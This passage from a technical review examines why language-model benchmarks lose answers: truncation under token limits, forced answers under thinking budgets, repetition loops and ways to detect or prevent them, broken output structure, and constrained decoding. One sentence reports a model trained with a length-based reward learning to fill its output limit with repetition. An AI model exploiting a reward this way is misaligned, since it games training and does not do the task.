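It would be natural to expect that half of the working is better than none. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, report the opposite for several models. They first measured how many tokens each model normally used on mathematics problems, then set limits at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number. They also asked the models to answer without any written working. On problems from the AIME competition, the results included:

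| Model | Limit, as share of normal tokens | Cut-off working | No working |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 17% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 7% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 17% | 67% |

The percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 problems, so the first row would be 5 correct answers against 16.

Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished working misleads the model into giving an answer that contradicts that working. A simpler explanation may be that the limit ends the output, so most of these runs contain no answer and score zero however good the working was. The 17% would then be the problems that the model happened to finish in half the usual number of tokens. The study counts only correct answers, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The limits also differ between the columns, because each is a share of the tokens the model normally uses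 in that condition.

The form of the reasoning also mattered. With 30% of its normal tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 43% of the problems when it reasoned in program code and none when it reasoned in comments written in ordinary language. Su and colleagues think that half-finished code still conveys the method. It's also possible that the answer was lost less often in the code condition because it came from running the code.

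The token limit reduced Grok 4.1's accuracy only modestly. It solved 97% with 70% of its normal tokens and still solved 83% with 10%. Su and colleagues leave the reason to future work. One possibility is that the service did not count Grok's hidden reasoning towards the limit, so the limit did not restrict that reasoning.

To find out whether unfinished reasoning leads a model to wrong answers, a tester would have to stop the reasoning at a chosen point, make the model answer, and compare that answer with one given without any reasoning. Both conditions would then produce readable answers.

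### Larger limits and reruns

The most direct remedy for truncation is a larger token limit. This usually raises PAR but lowers conditional accuracy, because the additional outputs that finish are long, and long outputs are more often wrong. A fall in conditional accuracy after raising the limit doesn't mean the model has become worse.

Raising the token limit also helps show why an answer is missing, since long but sound reasoning may then finish, while a loop usually just runs longer.

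Rerunning only the truncated outputs takes less compute than rerunning all of them, but it can inflate the score because only the truncated ones get a second attempt. In the example with varying lengths, half of the outputs fit within the limit at 131 steps. If the lengths of two attempts are independent, rerunning the other half at the same limit would raise PAR from 50% to 75%, even though the model hasn't changed. When a tester reruns truncated outputs at a higher limit, some of the improvement can come from the second attempt rather than the higher limit.

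A tester can avoid the problem in two ways. With an open model, the tester can save the truncated output and let the model continue from its last token. When the reasoning is hidden, as with OpenAI's reasoning models, the tester can rerun every problem at that depth under the new limit, including the ones that finished the first time.

### Thinking budgets and forced answers

A thinking budget sets a separate limit on the working and reserves some tokens for the answer. When the working reaches the budget, the software inserts the end-of-working marker and the model has to answer from the working done so far. Suppose the running sum has a total limit of 8,192 tokens, of which 500 are reserved for the answer. That leaves 7,692 tokens for the working, enough for the restated problem and 123 additions. Up to 123 steps, the model answers normally. At 200 steps it still gives a readable answer,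 but it has only the total after step 123 and has to guess the effect of the other 77 numbers.

The budget has turned lost answers into wrong ones. PAR stays near 100% at every depth, and conditional accuracy collapses instead. On tasks with few possible answers, forcing also adds lucky guesses. The first row below shows DeepSeek-R1's results on the hardest TRACEBench questions, and the other two are invented:

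| What happens to the 74 truncated outputs | Readable | Correct | PAR | Conditional accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 126 | 125 | 63% | 99.2% | 62.5% |
| With a higher limit, 60 finish and 54 of them are correct | 186 | 179 | 93% | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| All give a forced answer, and half are correct | 200 | 162 | 100% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

In the last row, accuracy rises by 18.5 points even if the forced answers are no better than coin flips.

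Forced answers are more useful when the model has already found the solution and is only checking it. Shojaee and colleagues traced where solutions appeared in the working of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the correct solution often came early, and the model then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles it came late, and on the hardest ones it never appeared. A fixed token budget would therefore do little harm on easy tasks and much more on deeper ones, which makes the measured effect of depth larger. The compressed Qwen models in the *ThinkBit* test gained from forced answers at 16,000 tokens. Many of their truncated runs must therefore have been close to a solution by then.

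Zhou and colleagues suggest a different kind of budget, in which a system estimates a task's complexity and adjusts the length of the working to fit. This could remove repeated checks and dead ends, but a 132-step sum would still need 132 additions, so beyond some depth the model would have to write less for each step or skip some. Any change in accuracy would then reflect both the depth and the reduced working.

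Whatever token budget a tester uses, the results should show which answers were forced as well as which were correct. Otherwise, a reader can't tell a model that added the numbers wrongly from one that was stopped at step 123.

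## Repetition loops that never reach an answer

A larger token budget doesn't help a model that keeps repeating itself. Zhou and colleagues sampled 100 parse failures from models other than DeepSeek-R1, and loops accounted for 87 of them. The problem is older than reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) credit a 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues with drawing broad attention to it as "neural text degeneration".

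### How a loop keeps itself going

Suppose a model working on the running sum has reached 31 + 8 = 39 and writes "Wait, let me check. 31 + 8 = 39." The next token could be "39", which starts the next subtraction, or "Wait", which repeats the check. Each check makes "Wait" more likely, because the text contains more examples of "Wait" in that position.

The temperature controls how often the software picks the less likely token. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before it converts the scores into probabilities. With two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so a 60% chance (3 to 2) becomes 69% (9 to 4). With invented probabilities, the chance of another "Wait" might be:

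| Checks already written | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 5 or more | 98% | 99.96% | 100% |

The chance that the loop continues is the product of these probabilities. If the working has already used about 600 tokens and each check takes 20, a limit of 8,192 tokens leaves room for about 380 checks. The chance that the loop lasts until the limit is 0.02% at temperature 1, 55% at 0.5 and 100% at 0. The total of 39 is correct throughout, but the model never gets to the subtraction.

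In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) use the same product to study real models. They repeated sentences up to 200 times in the input of 11 open models and calculated the probability that each model would continue the repetition. For a typical token, this probability was above 95% after one repetition. After 200, it was about 99.8% in the model least prone to repeat and practically 100% in the model most prone to repeat.

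A common setting called top-p makes loops worse. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90%. In the example, "Wait" reaches 90% by itself after three checks, so "39" is no longer available and the loop can't end. The chance of getting to that point at temperature 1 is 60% × 80% = 48%, so top-p raises the chance of an endless loop from 0.02% to 48%. Chen and Wang found that this setting trapped between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, and that none were trapped without top-p or a similar cutoff.

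A low temperature can have nearly the same effect without trapping the model completely. At temperature 0.6 with no cutoff, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the limit in 53 of 360 outputs on tasks such as writing JSON and tables, compared with 59 under its developers' recommended settings.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Circular Reasoning* why the probability rises. When their models chose the next token, they gave the most weight to the start of the text and the latest tokens. Once the latest tokens are all repetition, most of what influences the next choice is repetition too.

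### Loop rates on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They used six temperatures from 0 to 1 and collected 20 responses per problem at each. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, at least 20 times. These are the rates at temperature 0:

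| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Panda and colleagues also used temperature 0, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the largest fall in PAR in their arithmetic test. Loops are a plausible reason for that fall, but Panda and colleagues did not count them.

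Harder problems usually produced more loops. For each model, Pipis and colleagues picked the 20 easiest and 20 hardest problems, based on the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The comparison is by difficulty, not task depth, because a hard competition problem can have a short solution.

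The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end. Easy problems gave them more chances to reach that stage. A loop doesn't always mean that the model failed to solve the problem.

### Why a model repeats a step instead of taking the next one

OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on outputs from QwQ-32B, but it looped in 30% of its responses, compared with only 4% for QwQ-32B. If it had learned to copy QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues suspect that it learned some steps badly. They built a small puzzle to show how that could cause loops.

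In the puzzle, a path leads from a start point to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, each move goes towards the goal with probability 70% and returns to the start with probability 30%. Returning is easy to learn, but picking the right branch is hard. A model that can't tell the branches apart assigns a probability of 70/5 = 14% to each branch and 30% to returning. At temperature 0, it therefore returns to the start every time it reaches the junction.

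Small models trained on this puzzle behaved similarly. At temperature 0 they reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. Shortening the branches made the right choice easier to learn and almost eliminated the loops.

A higher temperature stopped the loops but didn't teach the model which branch to take. In a version whose training examples also explored wrong branches, the model reached the goal in 72% of cases at temperature 1, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect learner. Its outputs averaged 67.4 tokens instead of 24.6. The real models behaved similarly. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker models rarely looped but still wrote much more than QwQ-32B, so a model can run out of tokens even after it stops looping.

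Loops also occurred in a version where no step was hard to learn. The training examples chose among the five branches at random, and the model learned this almost perfectly, with only a slight preference for some branches. It tended to prefer the same branches each time it returned to the junction, so at temperature 0 it repeatedly tried the same one or two and succeeded in 44% of cases. In this version, a higher temperature raised success to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the outputs were as short as a perfect learner's.

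One of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses resembles the loops at the junction. On a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, the model kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations contained a useful new idea, compared with one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's. This is only one problem, but it suggests that the student model had little chance of making progress even when random sampling allowed it to leave the loop.

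### Loops of digits and loops of statements

Duan and colleagues wrote LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. Some ask for hundreds of decimal places of a root or a quotient, and others are long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The study separates numerical loops, in which the same digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. The percentages below are shares of all responses at each temperature:

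| Model | Numerical, 0.1 | Numerical, 0.6 | Numerical, 1.0 | Statement, 0.1 | Statement, 0.6 | Statement, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 61.4% | 44.9% | 3.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 38.1% | 24.3% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 26.4% | 18.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 19.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
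| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 49.7% | 17.9% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Raising the temperature removed most statement loops but left many numerical ones, and Phi-4-reasoning's numerical loops became more common. Duan and colleagues changed two other sampling settings at the same time, so temperature may not be the only cause of these changes. Models without reasoning training also produced numerical loops but rarely repeated statements.

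They report no clear link between loops and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Counting the two kinds of loop separately removes much of the conflict. At temperature 0.6, statement loops fell from 10.4% in Qwen3-8B to 4.3% in Qwen3-32B, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%, so the total hardly changed.

Commercial models from 2025 looped less often. With reasoning on, the LoopBench rate was 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost all the loops were numerical. Neither model looped on AIME 2025, so LoopBench rates are a poor guide to how often models loop on ordinary problems.

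Some LoopBench-style problems may cause loops because they have no solution. One published example places 16 numbers on the corners of a four-dimensional cube. Opposite corners must add up to 34, so the eight pairs total 272. Each of the cube's eight faces must add up to 68, and two opposite faces contain all 16 corners, so the total must also be 136, which is impossible. Phi-4-reasoning-plus ended up repeating a phrase from this problem. A loop on an impossible puzzle is still a failure to stop, but it isn't evidence that the model lost track of a long computation.

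### Circular meaning before repeated words

Statement loops usually begin before any sentence repeats. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Duan and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by these averages. Shortly before a loop, the model was still writing new sentences, but they kept falling into the same few groups. Many expressed doubt or announced another attempt, with openings such as "Wait" and "But".

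This gives a program a chance to raise the alarm early. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score how much each sentence's hidden state resembles a loop. A single high score could be a coincidence, so they keep a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where *xᵢ* is the score of sentence *i* and *r* is the average score in normal text. With *r* = 0.5, scores of −1, 1, 2 and 2 give totals of 0, 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The alarm sounds once the total has stayed above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

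Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses. Flagging a response at the first high total caught 72% to 86% of loops, but it also wrongly flagged 40% to 62% of normal responses.

These rates come from tests with similar numbers of looping and normal responses. If 50 of 1,000 responses looped, a detector that catches 74% of loops and has a 28% false alarm rate would catch 37 loops and interrupt 266 normal responses, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct. The method also needs access to hidden states, which commercial services don't normally provide.

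### Detecting loops in saved outputs

Loops are much easier to find after they have happened. The most common method is to count repeated n-grams, as Pipis and colleagues do, but the result depends heavily on the thresholds. When they required only ten copies of a 10-gram, QwQ-32B's loop rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read some of the newly flagged responses and found that nearly all were false positives, such as derivations that kept using the same algebraic expression.

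Even their strict rule can misclassify a correct answer as a loop. In the shortest solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, the two smallest disks make 768 of the 1,023 moves in a fixed pattern, and some three-move sequences occur about 85 times. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, each of these sequences takes about 30 tokens, so the solution would trigger the rule.

Chen and Wang's rule avoids this mistake because it counts only copies that directly follow one another, and the shortest Hanoi solution never contains the same block of moves twice in a row. Under the rule, a passage of at least four tokens must occur five times in a row, and the copies must cover at least 60 tokens in total.

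Either rule can fail on long decimals. One LoopBench problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes one digit per token, those zeros exceed the benchmark's limit of 500 tokens, so a correct answer would count as a numerical loop.

Another method is to compress the output with an ordinary file compressor. If normal working shrinks to a third of its size, an output with 10,000 characters of normal working and 40,000 characters of one repeated sentence would shrink to about a fifteenth, because the repeated part takes up almost no space once compressed. Compression is quick, but it doesn't show where the loop began, and a correct list of 700 zeros compresses just as well.

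None of these methods reliably catches a model that repeats an idea in new words. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "doom looping", in which a model generates thousands of tokens rephrasing the same uncertain fact. When a task has a known state, a program can check whether that state keeps coming back. In the running sum, the program would need to record the position in the list as well as the total, because adding 5 and then subtracting 5 returns to an earlier total without any loop.

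A repeated passage doesn't prove that the answer is lost, since some models escape the loop. Before attributing a lost answer to a loop, a tester should check that the repetition continues to the end of the output.

### Changing how the software picks tokens

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but its side effects vary by model. Chen and Wang tested 360 structured outputs per model, comparing the recommended settings against a temperature of 1 with no cutoff. Loops that reached the limit fell from 59 to 24 for Qwen3-4B and from 54 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the share of requested items that Llama produced fell from 66% to 47%, while Qwen's rose from 34% to 40%.

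A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Duan and colleagues used a mild penalty of 1.1 in all their tests of open models, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still looped on 92% of LoopBench at temperature 0.1. Stronger penalties can damage normal text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* found that a penalty of at least 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases, but at 1.30 a model wrote "I cannot help with thus".

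Repetition penalties are a particular problem for deep tasks, which need the same symbols repeatedly. A frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from a token's score for every earlier use. By the hundredth line of a running sum, the equals sign would have lost about 50 points, making it practically impossible to write. The model also has to copy each total into the next line, and the penalty discourages that too.

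DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is more selective. It lowers a token's score only if the token would extend a copy of an earlier passage, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, measured how often three small models extended a copy of at least four tokens. The rate was 12.4% without a remedy, 8.3% with a repetition penalty and 6.5% with DRY. Blocking repeated passages altogether lowered it to 4.3%, but in a separate test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, that method reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics by more than ten points. DRY did not measurably reduce accuracy in that test.

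Chen and Wang disagree with Weidmann about how much DRY harms accuracy. In their tests on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points. They attribute the drop to DRY's penalty on short repeats, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. The other, much larger Llama model may have been less affected. Neither side is neutral, since Weidmann invented DRY and Chen and Wang propose a replacement.

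DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so a loop made of very short lines never builds up a large penalty. All 199 loops that DRY failed to stop in Chen and Wang's tests had at most seven tokens between such breaks. A line like "31 + 8 = 39" is about that short, so DRY could fail to stop a model from repeating a sum.

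Their replacement counts how many times the same continuation has occurred and ignores the breaks. Across five models and 1,800 structured outputs, the results were:

| Method | Loops that reached the limit | Mathematics accuracy (two models) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 319 | Baseline |
| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY plus the count | 0 | No loss relative to DRY |
| The count alone | 1 | About the same as the baseline |

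Ending the loops recovered few answers, however. Adding DRY and the count reduced the number of Qwen3-4B outputs still looping at the token limit from 59 to 0, but the share of outputs that finished their working rose only from 62.2% to 65.6%, or about 12 more outputs out of 360. Most of the outputs that no longer looped must have run out of tokens anyway, or other outputs ran out instead. The limit was only 3,000 tokens, so a higher one might have let more of them finish.

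### Interrupting a loop

A program that detects a loop while the model is still writing can intervene, whereas discarding overlong responses only hides the problem. Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." They tested this on 50 numerical and 50 statement loops per model and counted the responses in which the reasoning ended within the next 4,000 tokens.

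After numerical loops, 58% to 80% did so, depending on the model. After statement loops, 58% to 82% did so when the program waited for three repetitions, and 66% to 88% when it used the early alarm. The early alarm did better for all eight models, but by only one to four responses out of 50 per model.

The study doesn't report whether the answers were correct. Interrupting a loop, like setting a thinking budget, can produce a wrong answer where there would have been none. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether these tests used random sampling, which could have ended some loops by itself.

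### Training against repetition

Training can cause loops as well as prevent them. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends partly on response length to train Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. Without a penalty for repeated n-grams, the model learned to fill its 1,024-token limit with repetition, and its accuracy was 13.3%. With the penalty, accuracy was 55.6% and responses averaged 64 tokens. Standard training without the length-based reward gave 56.7%, so the penalty mainly prevented damage from that reward. Qwen2.5 models didn't need the penalty.

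*MiroMind-M1* (2025) penalizes repetition more the earlier it begins, and reports more stable training on mathematics. Pipis and colleagues instead removed the loops from their second puzzle by changing the training examples. When the examples slightly favored branches that the path hadn't visited, success at temperature 0 rose from 44% to 100%. Nobody has shown that changing the examples this way works for a full-size reasoning model.

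*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) targets models that find the right answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning. In one example, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model correctly calculated 2,304 − 2,025 = 279, kept checking the result, and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. The paper's method, DASH, finds each point in the working where the model commits to an answer. It rewards the stretches that lead to a correct answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one.

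Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose slightly, from 58.1% with an existing training method to 59.5% with DASH added. On AIME 2025, the source of the example, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The model abandoned an approach 41% less often, but its responses stayed almost the same length. Lee and colleagues don't report how many responses looped or hit the limit, so it's unclear whether DASH reduces the number of lost answers.

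## Answers that arrive with broken structure

Some outputs neither loop nor hit the token limit. The model finishes normally but leaves nothing that the parser can use. On the running sum, such a structural failure could take any of these forms:

| Failure | What the model writes | Why the parser fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | `{"answer": 33` | The closing brace is missing |
| Merged lines | Five lines for the six totals, with "31 39" on one line | Later totals are on the wrong lines |
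| Undefined symbol | `<answer>T6</answer>` | Nothing in the output defines T6 |
| Scratch work | `print(total)` | This is code for printing the answer, without the answer |

Undefined symbols also occurred in TRACEBench. In the example with merged lines, all six totals are correct, but a parser that relies on line numbers accepts only the first two.

### Losing the place in a long text

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model without reasoning training, and measured failures like the merged lines. The prompt contains rules such as "lake -> stone" and a meaningless text of common nouns, ten to a line. The model has to copy out the whole text, replacing every word that has a rule and no others.

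Kutomanov raises the load by adding rules (from 1 to 256), adding distinct words, or repeating each word more often. The texts range from 20 to 10,240 words. Replacement density is the share of distinct words that have a rule. Since no replacement depends on another, the task has almost no depth. The model mainly has to keep track of its place in the text from one line to the next.

A program compares the output with the correct text line by line. It distinguishes a wrong word, a line with a missing or extra word, and a collapse, in which the output loses the structure of the text. In a collapse, the model either stops before the end of the text or skips, merges or adds lines, which puts later lines in the wrong place. Collapses occurred in 995 of 2,958 requests (33.6%). A faithful copy of the text would always have fit within the token limit.

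After the point of collapse, every replacement counts as wrong, even if the model made it correctly on a shifted line. A program that realigned the lines might recover some of these correct replacements.

Kutomanov fits one law to the rate of collapse and another to its place in the output. If ψ is the probability of collapse, *v* the number of words and *p* the replacement density, the first law is

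ln(ψ / (1 − ψ)) = −20.00 + 2.40 × log₂(v/20) + 12.25 × p^0.71.

It gives these probabilities:

| Words | 1 in 16 words replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.02% | 5% | 86% |
| 1,280 | 2% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 5,120 | 71% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Doubling the length multiplies the odds of collapse by about 11. If the model had the same chance of losing its place on every line, doubling the length would only double the odds, as long as collapses were rare. The risk per line must therefore rise, either as the model gets further into the output or with the total length of the text.

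The number of rules had no clear effect on collapse at a given length and density. All nine requests with 256 rules collapsed, but Kutomanov attributes this to their longer texts. Each doubling of the rule list did lower the odds of a correct replacement by about a third, so wrong words and lost structure depend on different kinds of load in this model.

The second law covers only the outputs that collapsed. The odds that the model has already lost the text are flat for about the first 40 words, then grow roughly as the word number to the power of 1.6. They also rise with density and with the share of the text already written. Kutomanov concludes that the risk depends on progress through the output rather than on the length of the text itself.

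Combining the two laws gives a less clear result. With half the words replaced, a 320-word text has a 5% chance of collapse, but a 1,280-word text has a 19% chance of collapsing by its 320th word, which suggests that length matters in itself. With every word replaced, the figures are 86% and 63%, so the longer text is less likely to collapse by that point. Both laws have wide margins of error, so it is still unclear whether length matters in itself.

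Kutomanov suggests that the model finds its place by matching the last words it wrote with the same words in the prompt. Replacement words never appear in the original text, so a high density of them leaves little to match. This would account for the effect of density, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### Copying hundreds of numbers into code

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models a list of decimals with about 28 digits each. The models had to write Python code that assigned each number to its own variable. A run counted as perfect if the code reproduced every number exactly.

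| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs | Average share copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 909 of 2,200 | 63.5% |
| 300 | 0 of 2,200 | 15.7% |
| 500 | 0 of 2,200 | 7.1% |

Small independent slips can't explain the results of the best model, gpt-oss-120b. It copied all 100 numbers correctly in each of roughly 200 runs, so its error rate was below about 0.015% per number. At that rate, at least 95% of its runs with 300 numbers should have been perfect, but none were.

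A limit on output length is a more likely explanation, so many of the partial copies may be truncated outputs. The model's best run contained 269 numbers from the list of 300 and 271 from the list of 500. The best runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20b contained 265 and 259. Haque and colleagues suspect either a length limit or a tendency to stop early, but they didn't have the output lengths to check. A limit of 4,096 tokens, for example, would allow about 15 tokens for each of 270 numbers, roughly enough for 28 digits and a variable name.

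Other outputs contained none of the numbers, a failure Haque and colleagues call derailment. It happened in 45% of runs with 300 numbers and 57% of runs with 500. With 300 numbers, gpt-oss-20b copied 214 in its median run but none in a quarter of its runs. The check matches exact text, so some runs counted as derailed may have produced programs that rounded every number.

Python can run a program without an error even if it contains only 200 of the 500 numbers. A test that checked only whether the code was valid could therefore give a PAR near 100% when most of the numbers were missing.

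### Code and derivations in place of the answer

A recursive language model is a system that stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect the prompt and can call a language model on parts of it. At recursion depth 1, those calls go to an ordinary model. At depth 2, the called model gets its own environment and can make further calls. Recursion depth differs from task depth because it adds steps to the system without changing the question.

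Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two open models with 20 questions per condition. One benchmark, S-NIAH, asks for a single item hidden in a long text. The other, OOLONG, requires the model to classify and count nearly every entry in a list. The scores were:

| Model and benchmark | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100% | 85% | 70% |
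| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

Some failures were structural. On one OOLONG question, Kimi K2 had to reply in the form "Answer: number". After 20 minutes at depth 1, it returned the Python lines `abbreviation_count = 5` and `print(f"Answer: {abbreviation_count}")`. It had apparently reached the answer 5 but put code meant for its workspace in its reply. At depth 2, DeepSeek v3.2 spent 12 minutes on a question that needed a short comparison and returned a long derivation that labeled and counted the entries.

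In other failures, the answer was readable but wrong. DeepSeek v3.2 at depth 2 was asked for the "magic numbers" in a text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

The scores are weak evidence that deeper recursion breaks the format. Wang ran each condition only once, and DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of only three questions. Wang also doesn't count how many failures were structural.

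DeepSeek's apparent gain from recursion on OOLONG is doubtful too. Wang inspected a run without recursion that scored 0% and found that the model had the answers but had wrapped them in long explanations. The rise from 0% to 42.1% may therefore come largely from better formatting, though Wang elsewhere treats it as a gain in reasoning.

### Heavy JSON and wrong answers

A required format can also lower accuracy when the parser extracts an answer from every output. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested four models on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. A short prompt asked them to think step by step. A much longer one required a JSON object with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. A third prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Average accuracy over three runs was:

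| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | Not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan reports no parse failures, but the parser takes the last number in the output when it can't read the JSON. With a 2,048-token limit, 49% of Haiku's JSON outputs were truncated, and nearly all of those scored as wrong. Truncated JSON is invalid, so a strict parser would have recorded about half of Haiku's JSON outputs as parse failures.

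Raising the token limit to 8,192 increased Haiku's accuracy with JSON to 84.0%. The gap to the short prompt shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7, so most of Haiku's loss came from truncation.

None of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were truncated, and the higher limit raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%, so its errors must have a different explanation. Fan proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for capacity. Keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field order would then leave less capacity for the mathematics, which would hurt models already near their limits.

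Two further tests fit this idea. In the first, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% using simpler JSON with a single reasoning field, about the same as without JSON. Its score was 47.1% with a version that had structured steps and 36.3% with the full version. In the second, the model scored 56.7% when it reasoned freely before writing the JSON, compared with 37.4% when it did both at once and 59.6% with the short prompt.

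The tests show that working inside a heavy format hurts GPT-4o-mini, but they don't show that capacity is the reason. The heavier formats are longer and more deeply nested, with more fields, and any of these differences could be the cause. Filling in an "approach" field early might also commit the model to a bad method, even without any competition for capacity.

There is also no independent measure of spare capacity. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate with the short prompt, but only Haiku's accuracy fell sharply with JSON. Fan notes that Sonnet's solutions are much shorter, with a median of 94 tokens against Haiku's 665 on problems that both models solved. This difference is a good reason to expect more truncation in Haiku, but it is weak evidence of how much attention a model must give to brackets.

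Sonnet's resistance to heavy JSON is also uncertain. It scored 93% in a separate batch but 60% and 63% in later reruns, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service, but a real format effect would also lower scores only with heavy JSON.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found no such weakness in Haiku with simpler formats on 500 MATH problems of mixed difficulty. Haiku scored 91.8% without a required format and about 3 points more with enforced JSON. If JSON itself used up capacity that Haiku needed, its score should have dropped. Fan's results for Haiku probably have more to do with the long list of fields and the low token limit than with JSON.

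### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents invalid syntax as the model writes. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the valid tokens' probabilities to add up to 100%.

Suppose the model has written `{"answer": ` and the rules require a whole number next. To keep the example simple, the number is a single token. With invented probabilities for a short and a long task, the constraint has this effect:

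| Task | Constraint | Correct number | Wrong number | Anything else (lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Short | Yes | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Long | No | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Long | Yes | 25% | 75% | 0% |

Of every 100 answers on the long task, the constraint turns the 60 that were lost into 15 correct answers and 45 wrong ones. Conditional accuracy stays at 85.7% on the short task and 25% on the long one. PAR rises from 70% on the short task and 40% on the long one to 100% on both, so the results no longer show that the longer task loses more answers. The drop in accuracy from the short task to the long one grows from 50 to 60.7 percentage points.

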